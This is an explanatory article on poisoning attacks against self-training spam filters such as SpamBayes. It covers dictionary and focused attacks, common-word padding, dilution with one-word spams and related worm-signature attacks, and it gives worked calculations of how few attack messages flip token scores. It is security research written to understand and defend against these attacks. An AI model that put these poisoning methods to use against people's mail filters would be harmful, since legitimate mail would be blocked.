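# Dictionary and Focused Poisoning Attacks on Self-Training Spam Filters

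## How does a spam filter learn from its users' mail?

A spam filter separates legitimate email, or ham, from unsolicited email, or spam. Many filters count how often each word appears in past ham and past spam, then classify a new message by the words in it. The most convenient source for these counts is the mail that the filter's own users receive. A filter that regularly retrains on such mail is a self-training filter. Because anyone can email these users, an attacker can write some of the filter's training data. Poisoning is placing chosen messages or labels in that data to change what the filter learns.

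In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried this on SpamBayes, a free filter that people had by then downloaded more than 700,000 times. Their paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describes two attacks. In a dictionary attack, the spammer sends messages containing a large vocabulary, and the retrained filter then misjudges legitimate mail in general. The victim switches the filter off and sees the spammer's advertisements. In a focused attack, the messages contain words that the attacker expects in one particular legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and the filter keeps that message from its recipient. Both attacks exploit the filter's ordinary calculations and require no break-in or software bug.

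### From delivery to retraining

When a message arrives, the filter splits it into tokens (words and other strings) and looks up a score for each. It combines these into one score for the message and compares that score with fixed thresholds. SpamBayes then classifies the message as ham, spam or unsure. The mail program files the message accordingly, and the user may correct the classification. The filter later adds new messages, with their labels, to its training set and recomputes the token scores, so it may score future messages slightly differently.

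Nelson and colleagues consider an organisation that runs one copy of SpamBayes for all its staff and retrains it periodically, for instance weekly, on all the mail they receive. They expect a personal filter to be about equally vulnerable. A shared filter, however, gives an attacker more addresses to target, because a message to any employee becomes training data for the filter they all use.

Retraining is necessary because mail changes. In the SpamBayes FAQ (2009), the developers advise users to train on recent mail because both their interests and the look of spam change over time. Old examples can also teach a filter the wrong lesson. SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, a set of notes by the project's volunteers, describes people who trained on current spam and old ham, and whose filters quickly learned to treat any message dated 2001 as ham. A filter will also often classify the first advertisement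 from a shop where the user is a customer as unsure, but a little training on that shop's mail corrects this.

Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that training data and future data come from the same distribution. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that real data often violate this assumption without any attack, and that an attacker with some control over the data can easily violate it on purpose. Continuous retraining relaxes the assumption because the filter adapts as the mail changes. However, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) notes that a learner that keeps changing gives an adversary the chance to steer the changes, and that a gradual attack of this kind may be hard to detect.

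### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes grew out of programmer Paul Graham's 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*, which proposed filtering by word probabilities. Gary Robinson reworked the statistics, and Tim Peters and other Python programmers wrote and tested the code. Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003) describes most of the method.

The filter first breaks each message into tokens. It splits the body text at white space, skips words of fewer than three characters, and replaces words of more than twelve with a generic token that records only the first letter and the length. It also makes tokens from the headers, the lines at the top of a message that give the sender, recipients, date and so on. By default, the filter ignores word order. It also ignores repetition within a message, because it counts the messages that contain a token rather than the token's occurrences.

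For every token w the filter then computes a raw score from two proportions:

b(w) = spam messages containing w ÷ all spam messages

g(w) = ham messages containing w ÷ all ham messages

P(w) = b(w) ÷ (b(w) + g(w))

A raw score of 0 means that the token has appeared only in ham, and a score of 1 that it has appeared only in spam. (The Berkeley papers write the same fraction in whole counts, which comes to the same thing once one multiplies through by the two totals.)

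In a training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 500 of the ham and 50 of the spam has a g(w) of 0.10, a b(w) of 0.01, and a raw score of 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.09. Because the score is computed from proportions, it doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the two classes. If the user had 1,000 ham and 9,000 spam, and the word still occurred in a tenth of the ham and a hundredth of the spam, its raw score would still be about 0.09. Robinson wanted each message to be judged by its own contents, whatever share of the inbox is spam.

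Rare words need a correction. A word that has turned up in a single message, which was spam, has a raw score of 1, and nobody should conclude from one message that the word never occurs in ham. Robinson therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) ÷ (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the default score for a word that has not appeared in training, and s is the strength of that default, measured in messages. The filter uses f(w) as the token score. When N(w) is zero, f(w) equals x. As N(w) grows, f(w) depends more on the training messages and less on x.

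Robinson suggested x = 0.5 and s = 1 as starting points and left the final values to testing. Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, confirmed on the project's mailing list that SpamBayes kept 0.5 as the default for unknown words. With a somewhat weaker prior of s = 0.45, a word that occurs in 5 ham messages and no spam scores (0.45 × 0.5) ÷ (0.45 + 5), or about 0.04, instead of its raw score of 0. With s = 1 it would score 0.08, so the exact value of s matters little even for a word this rare, and hardly at all for the word in 550 messages.

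The following table gives the scores of example words in the training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, with x = 0.5 and s = 0.45.

| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Raw score | Token score | Can it affect a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.5 | No |

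The last column reflects a further step, in which SpamBayes drops every token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps at most 150 of the rest, choosing those furthest from 0.5. This removes very common words, which don't help distinguish spam from legitimate mail. It also removes words that never appeared in training. Peters observed that gibberish in a message therefore has no effect on its score, though training on gibberish does bloat the database. A new word must appear in training before it can affect a message's score, but one spam message is enough to raise the word's own score from 0.5 to 0.84.

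The filter now has up to 150 numbers and needs one. It uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent significance tests. Multiply n scores together, take the natural logarithm and multiply by −2. If the scores were independent random draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result would follow a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. A result far out in the tail of that curve is therefore evidence that the scores are not random and lean towards 0. In symbols:

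H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w); 2n)

The sum runs over the n selected tokens, and χ²( · ; 2n) is the cumulative distribution function of a chi-squared variable with 2n degrees of freedom, which gives the probability that the variable is at or below a given value. H is close to 0 when the message contains many words that strongly indicate ham.

One such number would not do, because a product responds far more to values near 0 than to values near 1. Changing a factor from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the product tenfold, while changing one from 0.99 to 0.999 barely moves it. Hammy words would dominate. Robinson's remedy was to run the same calculation a second time with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). The result, S, comes close to 0 when the message contains many strongly spammy words. The message score combines the two:

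I = (1 + H − S) ÷ 2

For a clear ham H is near 0 and S near 1, so I is near 0. For a clear spam it is the other way round and I is near 1. (The project's own notes use the letters H and S in the opposite sense, with a high H for ham. The final score is the same.)

For example, a short message might have only two selected tokens, the words from the first two rows of the table, which score 0.09 and 0.04. H is then about 0.02 and S about 0.99, which gives a message score of about 0.02. Adding a word that has occurred in 5 spam messages and no ham, with a token score of 0.96, raises H to 0.08 and lowers S to 0.35, so the message score rises to 0.36. Adding a second spammy word, with a token score of 0.91, brings H and S both to 0.18 and the message score to 0.5. Real messages have many more tokens, so a single word rarely changes the score this much, but spammy words still raise it.

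The method treats tokens as independent, though they are not. For example, a message containing the name of a friend who programs in Python is more likely than most to contain the word "Python". Robinson granted this but argued that it does no harm, because independence is part of a null hypothesis that the filter is meant to reject. He also reported that the method had outperformed the usual "naive Bayes" combination in large tests, though he did not claim to know why. His argument seems to understate the problem somewhat, because the developers of SpamBayes found that tokens from web-style formatting, such as font and table commands, occurred together so often that they unfairly penalized legitimate formatted mail. They got their best results by removing most of these tokens.

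### The thresholds and the unsure verdict

SpamBayes classifies a message by comparing its score with two thresholds. Nelson and colleagues give the defaults as 0.15 and 0.9, so a message is ham if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and unsure in between. The SpamBayes FAQ and *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* (Meyer, 2005) put the lower default at 0.20. Tony Meyer was one of the SpamBayes developers, so the Berkeley group probably used a different version or configuration. The discrepancy should make little difference on clean mail, because scores cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1, and few messages fall between 0.15 and 0.20. All the Berkeley results discussed here use 0.15.

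The gap between the thresholds is deliberately lopsided. A false positive, meaning a legitimate message classified as spam, harms the user much more than spam in the inbox, so the filter classifies a message as spam only on strong evidence. Messages with strong evidence on both sides, such as spam that one friend forwards to another with a comment, score between the thresholds. According to Meyer, SpamBayes users typically see no false positives because the messages that another filter would wrongly discard are classified as unsure. He did not attribute this to greater accuracy.

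This works as long as few messages are marked unsure. Meyer put the usual share at between one and five per cent of mail. Someone who receives 200 messages a day then has between two and ten to look through, which is a chore people will actually do. At fifty per cent they would have a hundred, and they might as well have no filter. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, which the user must search for anything important, while others leave them in the inbox, where the user must pick out the spam by hand. Nelson and colleagues conclude that a legitimate message marked unsure is nearly as bad for the user as a false positive. An attacker can therefore do serious damage by pushing the scores of legitimate mail above 0.15, the threshold for unsure, even if they never pass 0.9, the threshold for spam. For this reason the Berkeley experiments count legitimate mail marked as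 unsure alongside legitimate mail marked as spam.

### How an attacker's message gets into the training set

Filters differ in which messages they learn from, and this affects what an attacker has to do. The simplest approach is to train on every message that arrives, so an attacker only has to send mail to add to the training set. Each message's label may come from the users or from the filter's own classification. SpamProbe, another statistical filter, learns automatically from incoming mail as it classifies it, and the user makes corrections afterwards.

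Under a second regime, the filter trains only on mail that people have labelled by hand. This is no safer against a poisoner, because the attack messages are spam and an honest user will label them as spam, which is what the attacker wants. In practice, this regime can differ little from the first. The web page where SpamBayes users review their mail has the boxes already ticked according to the filter's verdicts, so the user corrects the odd error and trains on the whole batch.

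The third regime is to train only on mistakes. SpamBayes recommends a version of this: users first train the filter on ten or twenty messages each of spam and legitimate mail, then only on false positives, missed spam and unsure messages. According to Meyer, earlier tests had shown that training on fewer messages makes the filter faster and more accurate and keeps its database smaller. His own 2005 evaluation did not clearly support this. The entry that trained on every message had a slightly lower overall ranking error than the one that trained selectively (0.172 against 0.209), but the two also used different tokens, so the difference can't be attributed to the training regime alone.

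To get into a training set of mistakes, an attack message has to fool the current filter or at least leave it unsure. Nelson and colleagues thought that an attacker may be able to write messages that do this and still carry the poison. Barreno (2008) went further in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, and wrote that it may not be difficult. There is some reason to agree, since a message full of everyday words contains many hammy tokens and could well be classified as unsure. But the attack should become harder to continue as it succeeds, because once the filter has learned to recognise such messages as spam, they are no longer mistakes and it stops training on them. The Berkeley experiments do not settle how easily attack messages can get in, because the researchers placed them directly in the training set. The attacker's access is less certain in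 this regime than in the other two.

However the filter is trained, the attacks work only if some of the attacker's messages end up in the training data. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption, and they restrict it in two ways.

Their attacker can write any message body but cannot choose the headers. SpamBayes also takes tokens from the headers, so the attacker has little control over part of the evidence about each message. That part is substantial, since the developers of SpamBayes found that a filter could do very well on headers alone or on bodies alone, and did best with both. Real senders control some headers, such as the subject line, so the restriction probably makes this attacker somewhat weaker than a real one.

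The other restriction on the attacker is that the filter always trains on attack messages as spam. Attack messages labelled as ham could teach the filter to let later spam through, but Barreno and colleagues judged that the ability to plant them would add little to an attack meant to block legitimate mail.

Barreno thought only the most sophisticated users could realistically be expected to notice odd messages and keep them out of the training set. They would need some idea of which spam might damage the filter and which was merely spam. He added that an attacker could adjust the messages to get past simple checks on their length or mix of words. He chose not to pursue that arms race, so the original results apply to a victim who does not screen messages before training.

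### Three distinctions between attacks

In 2006, before the Berkeley group developed its poisoning attacks, Barreno and colleagues proposed sorting attacks on learning systems along three axes. Most of the later literature on spam filters can be understood in these terms.

An attack can come at training time or at test time. A training-time attack, which Barreno and colleagues call causative in their 2010 survey of the field, changes the data from which the filter learns. A test-time attack, which they call exploratory, leaves the filter unchanged and looks for messages that it misclassifies. For example, a spammer might disguise suspicious words, or pad an advertisement with innocent ones, to get it past the filter. These were the attacks that spammers were known to use against working filters at the time of the survey.

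Attacks also differ in the type of error they aim to cause. An integrity attack gets spam through the filter, while an availability attack stops legitimate mail, usually by causing false positives. The 2006 paper defined availability attacks more broadly, as those that cause so many errors of both kinds that the system is unusable. The 2010 version narrowed this to a denial of service.

Finally, an attack can be targeted, aimed at one or a few messages, or indiscriminate, affecting a broad class. The Berkeley group acknowledged that the difference is a matter of degree.

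The axes are independent, so they yield eight combinations. The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate training-time attack on availability, and the focused attack differs only in being targeted. As an example of a training-time attack on integrity, Barreno and colleagues imagine a watch seller who first sends the harmless-looking text "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Once the filter has learned this text as ham, the seller rearranges its words into a sales pitch, which a filter that ignores word order cannot distinguish from the original.

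To measure their attacks, Nelson and colleagues drew messages from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails (52,790 spam and 39,399 ham). The corpus is based on real email from the Enron corporation, and its creators took care that the spam they added had no obvious artefacts that would identify it.

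## Where did the idea of poisoning a spam filter come from?

Within months of Graham's *A Plan for Spam*, more than 30 statistical filters were available, and people were asking how spammers would evade them. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) answered that spammers could use fewer incriminating words or add more innocent ones, but he did not expect adding words to work.

Graham's own filter scored a message using only the fifteen tokens whose scores were furthest from 0.5. In his example, the word "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. It is about 33 times as frequent in spam, so its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by about 33. To cancel that, a spammer needs a word that is about 33 times as frequent in the recipient's legitimate mail as in spam. Neutral words such as "onion" leave the odds unchanged, however many the spammer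 adds. The names of the recipient's friends and family and the vocabulary of their work would help, but these differ between recipients, and Graham saw no way for a spammer to learn them.

Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, described spam padded with random dictionary words or with passages from books and news stories. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail, so they made little difference, and the passages didn't resemble the mail he received. Random sender names even helped his filter, because he had no correspondents with names like Krystal or Louella. But he warned that spammers could come up with more effective text. Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, a post to a security mailing list, also thought that random words fooled only crude filters. Better filters soon learned that the added words occurred mostly in spam, which made the padded messages easier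 to catch.

### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

Spam filters based on Bayes' theorem were called Bayesian filters, and padding spam with legitimate-seeming words to fool them was called Bayesian poisoning. Companies that sold filters disagreed about whether it worked. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) collected their claims. Postini warned that the padding could get spam past a filter, and that users who then corrected the error would train the filter to treat good words as signs of spam. Cloudmark's chief scientist also said the padding worked. Process Software said such tricks were common in spam but had little success.

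Graham-Cumming pointed out that Postini and Cloudmark sold filters that were not Bayesian, while Process Software and Graham had Bayesian ones. He was not neutral either, since he worked on POPFile, a free Bayesian filter, but he had also attacked it. In 2004 he added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04 per cent of the altered copies. He then sent a single user 10,000 spam messages, each with random words and a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender when a message has got through. A second Bayesian filter learned from the results a small set of words that would get a spam message delivered. The attack worked, but it was impractical, and users could stop it by turning off remote images.

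The winning words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which would mean little in most people's mail. This supports Graham's view that innocent words are personal, but they aren't necessarily secret. In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) quoted an objection from Skip Montanaro, who thought he could have skipped the 10,000 messages and taken words from his own web pages and public posts. A program that harvests email addresses from the web could save a few such words with each address. Another participant in the discussion described an even simpler trick, sending the spam as a reply to one of the victim's public posts, with the original text included. Tailoring spam in these ways still takes far more work per recipient than sending one message to millions of people.

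Graham-Cumming's 2006 article reviewed other researchers' tests, which gave mixed results. Greg Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common English ones, but failed against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test messages had minimal headers, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that adding random or common words did not work against a simple Bayesian filter, but adding words chosen for being more frequent in legitimate mail did. Retraining the filter defeated their attacks, even when the new training data contained poison.

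All of these tests measured whether adding words to a spam gets it delivered. Graham-Cumming called this a type I attack. He distinguished it from a type II attack, which makes innocent words count as spammy in the filter's database and so causes false positives later.

Graham's argument is much weaker against type II attacks, which try to cause false positives. A spammer who wants a spam delivered needs words that already count as strong evidence of legitimate mail for that recipient, but a type II attack only needs words that the recipient's legitimate mail will contain. Anyone who speaks the language can list thousands of these, and wrong guesses do the attack little harm. The message doesn't have to reach the inbox either, because a filter that catches it and trains on it as spam will still raise the spam scores of its words. Zdziarski saw this learning as an advantage for the filter.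 It does protect against type I attacks, but it exposes the filter to type II attacks when legitimate mail uses the same words.

### Poisoning with common words

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tested a type II attack four years before the Berkeley group did. Their report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, is the direct forerunner of the dictionary attack. It is also an exception to the commercial pattern, because Mason worked for Network Associates, whose SpamKiller was one of the products the report lists as using a learning filter.

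They reasoned that speakers of a language share a small core vocabulary that makes up much of what they write. They used a published list of the 1,000 most common English words as that core. Their test mail was Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Ling-Spam was compiled independently of the list, yet 982 of the 1,000 words occurred in it and made up 43 per cent of its text by word count.

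Stern and colleagues added 100 words from the list to the body of every spam message and two to its subject line. They drew the words at random, with each word equally likely and repeats allowed, so each word ended up in about 10 per cent of the spam. Suppose one of these words originally occurs in 5 per cent of legitimate mail and 1 per cent of spam, and the training set has equal amounts of both. After the attack, the word occurs in about 10.6 per cent of the spam, and its raw score rises from 0.17 to 0.68, which makes it evidence for spam instead of ham.

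The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the presence of each word as independent evidence. One version used every word, and the other left out words that carried little information about whether a message was spam. The researchers trained each version on nine tenths of the collection, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every message. They reported precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really were spam, and recall, the share of spam that the filter caught. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of false positives that these figures imply.

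| Filter | Precision | Recall | Legitimate messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words, clean | 0.847 | 0.996 | 87 (3.6%) |
| All words, poisoned | 0.671 | 1.000 | 235 (9.8%) |
| Pruned, clean | 0.945 | 0.996 | 28 (1.2%) |
| Pruned, poisoned | 0.845 | 1.000 | 88 (3.7%) |

Poisoning roughly tripled the number of blocked legitimate messages in both versions. This is a serious loss, though about nine in ten legitimate messages still got through in the worst case. The attack was heavy, since every spam message in the training and test sets carried the added words. The unpruned filter was also poor to begin with, blocking 3.6 per cent of legitimate mail before the attack.

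### Why the scores can only rise

Stern and colleagues backed the experiment with a short proof. For each word w, their filter estimates q(w), the probability that a message containing it is spam:

q(w) = σ · b(w) ÷ (σ · b(w) + λ · g(w))

This is the raw score of SpamBayes, except that the filter weights the proportions b(w) for spam and g(w) for ham by σ and λ, the shares of spam and ham in the training set.

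Adding common words to spam raises b(w) for those words and leaves the other three quantities unchanged. Therefore q(w) must rise or stay the same, and 1 − q(w), the probability that the message is legitimate, must fall or stay the same. For a whole message, the filter combines the words into a score Q:

Q = σ · ∏ q(w) ÷ (σ · ∏ q(w) + λ · ∏ (1 − q(w)))

The products are taken over the words in the message. No factor q(w) has decreased and no factor 1 − q(w) has increased, so the message score cannot fall.

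The proof covers both spam and legitimate mail, which fits the finding that the poisoned filters missed no spam. A spammer who pads advertisements this way makes them less likely to be delivered.

It also assumes that the poison is in spam that people would have sent anyway. If an attacker sends extra messages, the total number of spam messages rises, so any word missing from the extra ones occurs in a smaller share of all spam, and its score drops.

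### The spammers' dilemma and the proposed defence

Stern and colleagues did not consider the attack an immediate danger. Existing filters had already learned stable scores from clean mail, so the poison would take a long time to have a measurable effect. New filters with no clean mail to learn from would be more vulnerable.

They also thought that the attack would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers, who would face the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In this dilemma, two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If all the large spammers padded their mail, filters would get worse and users might lose faith in them. But a spammer who stopped padding would have a better chance of delivery than the competitors who continued, and would also weaken the poisoning.

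One possible defence is to ignore the most common words. The filter would then have to rely on rarer words, whose scores are less reliable because they are based on fewer messages. In extreme cases it would have to ignore the message body and classify the message by its headers alone.

Stern and colleagues preferred to weight each word by its "trustworthiness", meaning how hard it is for a stranger to guess that the word belongs to the user's active vocabulary. The filter would move the scores of easily guessed words towards 0.5 and leave the scores of personal words, such as familiar names, unchanged. Graham had argued that spammers could not guess such words, and this proposal would use his observation as a defence. They report no test of it. It would presumably be less effective against an attacker who knows the victim, or who has collected the victim's words from the web as Montanaro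 suggested.

The idea quickly reached other filter developers. A slide from a 2004 talk about SpamAssassin, a free filter with a learning component, called it "an attack that does work". The slide described choosing words that match conversational English and getting users to train the filter on the resulting spam.

### Diluting the evidence with one-word spams

An attacker can send extra messages to lower words' spam scores, an attack Graham-Cumming tested in 2006. A word's score depends on the share of spam that contains it, so a flood of spam without the word will lower its score. With enough of these messages, real spam might pass as ham.

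For example, a word that occurs in 10 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate mail has a raw score of 0.91 under the SpamBayes formula. If the attacker sends 100 extra messages without the word for every real spam message, the word occurs in only about 0.1 per cent of spam, and its raw score falls to 0.09.

Graham-Cumming used a naive Bayes filter that trained on every message, using its own classification as the label. He trained it on a public collection from the SpamAssassin project and tested it on 10,075 of his own messages, 3,417 of them spam. Without an attack, it caught 99.80 per cent of the spam and misclassified 0.06 per cent of the legitimate mail. He then mixed in messages whose body was just eight random letters, such as HLAHEJGE. Each had the header of a real spam message so that the filter would always classify it as spam and learn from it.

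He increased the number of these messages in steps, from 10 to 100 for every real spam. At the highest level, 341,700 attack messages, the share of spam caught fell to about 97 per cent, and 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages got through. That is more than 3,000 attack messages for each real spam delivered. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail, because the attack lowered scores in general. The copied headers may have limited the damage, since the filter kept learning from them which header tokens were typical of spam.

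Graham-Cumming judged the attack impractical and easy to defeat, either by deleting rare words from the database or by not training on every message. Deleting rare words should help a filter that divides by the total number of words. On its own, it would not help a filter that divides by the number of messages, such as SpamBayes, because the extra messages would still count. Overall, he concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable, and that it deserved more research.

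### Parallels in worm detection

Meanwhile, researchers in network security had a similar problem with worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Some defences used captured traffic to learn signatures, which are patterns for recognising a worm, and blocked whatever matched. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song showed how a worm's author could mislead such a system even if every sample it trained on had the correct label.

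Their correlated outlier attack targets the Bayesian version of Polygraph, a worm signature generator. This version scores a new sample using only the features that are more frequent in worm samples than in harmless traffic. For each such feature in the sample, it divides the frequency in worm samples by the frequency in harmless traffic, then multiplies the results. The attacker chooses harmless features that tend to occur together in a small part of ordinary traffic and puts a random selection of them into each copy of the worm.

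Suppose the attacker chooses ten features, each found in 5 per cent of harmless traffic, and puts three of them in each copy of the worm. Each feature then occurs in 30 per cent of worm samples and contributes a factor of 6, so the three in a copy contribute 6³, or 216. If the code the worm needs to work occurs in one harmless sample in 100,000, it contributes a further factor of 100,000, and the copy scores about 22 million. But a harmless request that happens to contain all ten features scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

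A harmless request now scores higher than the worm, so no threshold can separate them. In general, let α be the number of chosen features, β the fraction of them in each worm copy, p the frequency of each in harmless traffic, and w the frequency there of the code the worm needs. The attack succeeds if β is greater than p and

(β ÷ p)^(α − αβ) ≥ 1 ÷ w

The defender must either let the worm through or block the ordinary requests. The attacker can also choose features that determine which kind of request would be blocked. The attack is easier if the attacker can add "chaff", samples that the system mistakes for worms and that exist only to carry the chosen features.

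Newsome and colleagues suggested that the attack would also apply to Bayesian spam filters. A spammer could add the jargon of a profession, or words typical of a job offer, to spam messages. A filter that trained on them might block a real job offer, and a user who foresaw this might hesitate to mark the messages as spam. They thought an attack tailored to one person would probably succeed but would not be profitable for a spammer. They did not test any of this on a spam filter.

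*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack that is also meant to make a defence block legitimate traffic. The target was Autograph, which learns signatures from computers that behave suspiciously. The attacker's computer first behaves suspiciously, then sends requests that resemble legitimate ones. Autograph generates signatures from these requests and blocks real users who send similar ones. Unlike the correlated outlier attack, the allergy attack depends on the system mistaking harmless samples for worms. Padded spam is closer to the correlated outlier attack because it really is spam.

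One remedy is to check each new signature against a collection of normal traffic before using it. In a 2007 follow-up, Chung and Mok argued that this check fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they described two attacks it cannot stop.

### What the Berkeley paper added

Nelson and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that their attacks used ideas similar to those of the worm researchers, but noted that Newsome and colleagues had not tried the correlated outlier attack on a real system and had made assumptions that do not fit SpamBayes. Polygraph ignores features that are more common in harmless traffic, whereas SpamBayes treats words typical of ham as evidence that a message is ham. Poisoning such a word can therefore remove evidence for ham and may also turn the word into evidence for spam.

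The Berkeley paper did not cite the 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, and neither did *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009), a later book chapter on the same work. In *interesting paper*, a 2008 message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason called the Berkeley work "very similar" to the 2004 report and added that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years between.

He was right about the mechanism, since both attacks put ordinary words into spam and rely on the filter to learn from it. But Stern and colleagues imagined the major spammers all padding their advertisements with about a hundred common words. The Berkeley attacker instead sends separate messages of up to tens of thousands of words each, which need to make up only about 1 per cent of the training set. A single sender could do this without padding any advertisements or cooperating with rivals, so the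 prisoner's dilemma is much less of an obstacle.

Nelson and colleagues also varied how much the attacker knew, from only the victim's language to the words of one expected message, and they tested two defences. The focused attack changes the attacker's incentives, because a company that uses it to block a competitor's bid keeps the benefit for itself, while a spammer who ruins a filter with a dictionary attack helps every other spammer too.

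## How does a dictionary attack make a filter unusable?

A dictionary attack does its damage through the user's reaction. Nelson and colleagues point out that even users who keep the filter on see more spam, because they have to search the spam and unsure folders for lost legitimate messages.

In the Berkeley experiments, Barreno and colleagues measured the filter's errors and judged that users would find it unusable once it marked 10 per cent of legitimate mail as spam. That judgement seems safe, because someone who receives 100 legitimate messages a day would lose ten of them without knowing which ten.

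### From the word list to the verdict

The body of each attack message contains a very long list of words, such as a whole English dictionary, and may also contain an ordinary advertisement. When the filter retrains on these messages as spam, each message raises the spam count of every listed word by one. The attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within a message, because SpamBayes counts the messages that contain a word, not the number of times it appears.

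Take again the training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and add 101 attack messages, which make up 1 per cent of the enlarged set. The common word from the earlier example occurs in 500 ham and 50 spam messages. After the attack its figures are:

b(w) = (50 + 101) ÷ (5,000 + 101) = 0.0296

g(w) = 500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1

P(w) = 0.0296 ÷ (0.0296 + 0.1) = 0.23

The raw score has risen from 0.09 to 0.23, so the word is still evidence for ham, though weaker. The rare word occurs in 5 ham messages and no spam. Its figures become:

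b(w) = 101 ÷ 5,101 = 0.0198

g(w) = 5 ÷ 5,000 = 0.001

P(w) = 0.0198 ÷ (0.0198 + 0.001) = 0.952

f(w) = (0.45 × 0.5 + 106 × 0.952) ÷ (0.45 + 106) = 0.95

The rare word's token score has risen from 0.04 to 0.95, changing the word from strong evidence for ham to strong evidence for spam.

The table applies the same calculation to several words. The last column gives the number of attack messages that would bring each word's score to 0.5 or just above it.

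| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Token score before | Token score after 101 attack messages | Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 500 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 | none |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

The words in the top two rows have the same score before the attack, but the score of the word that occurs in fewer messages changes much more. SpamBayes had never seen the word in the fourth row and ignored it before the attack, but afterwards it is the strongest evidence for spam in the table. The word in the last row occurs in most spam and most legitimate messages, so the attack barely changes its score.

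Before the attack, the short message whose only two selected tokens were the common word and the rare word scored 0.02, which is clearly ham. With the new token scores, H is 0.55 and S is 0.16, so the message scores 0.69 and the filter marks it as unsure. Longer messages score higher because they contain more words that now indicate spam. A message with ten words like the common one and ten like the rare one scores 0.93, which is above the spam threshold.

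Real messages also contain tokens whose scores the attacker can't easily affect, especially header tokens. Suppose a message has ten rare words that now score 0.95 and ten header tokens that still score 0.04. The two groups nearly cancel out, and the message scores about 0.5. This is probably one reason why poisoned filters mark much of the ham as unsure rather than as spam.

### Why rare words change first

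With 101 attack messages in the training set, every word on the attacker's list occurs in at least 2 per cent of the spam. Most words in a language occur in a far smaller share of messages than that. Any listed word that occurs in a smaller share of the ham than of the spam gets a raw score above 0.5, whatever its score was before.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later paper involving several of the Berkeley researchers, relates this to Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The word ranked 10,000th thus occurs about a hundredth as often as the word ranked 100th. The most common words have scores based on many training messages, which makes them hard to shift, but most other words have scores based on only a handful, which a few attack messages can outweigh.

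The words that are easiest to poison are also the least likely to appear in the victim's future mail, so a single rare word would be a poor target. But rare words are so numerous that a typical message contains several, even though nobody can predict which. The attacker therefore needs a list long enough to include all or most of them, and can then expect to affect most messages.

Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), traces the weakness to two assumptions in SpamBayes. The filter estimates each token's score separately, and only the tokens present in a message affect the verdict. Huang and colleagues add that the attacker has very little power over any single word, because they can only choose whether to include it. However, one message can include tens of thousands of words, and it shifts each word's score as much as if it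 contained only that word.

Robinson's correction for rare words doesn't prevent this, because it gives its default score the weight of only about half a message, against 101 attack messages. A much larger weight would weaken the attack. With s = 100, for example, the rare word's score would rise only to 0.73. But the word would have scored 0.48 before the attack, which is within the range that SpamBayes ignores, so the filter would lose this evidence for ham even without an attack.

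### Is it best to include every word?

Nelson and colleagues argue that the dictionary attack approximates the best possible attack. They let the attacker send one message, a, and represent what the attacker knows about the victim's next legitimate message, m, by a probability distribution p. This gives the probability that each word will appear in m. The attacker wants the choice of a that makes the expected score of m as high as possible:

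max over a of E[I_a(m)], with m drawn from p

Here I_a(m) is the score that the filter gives m after training on a as spam.

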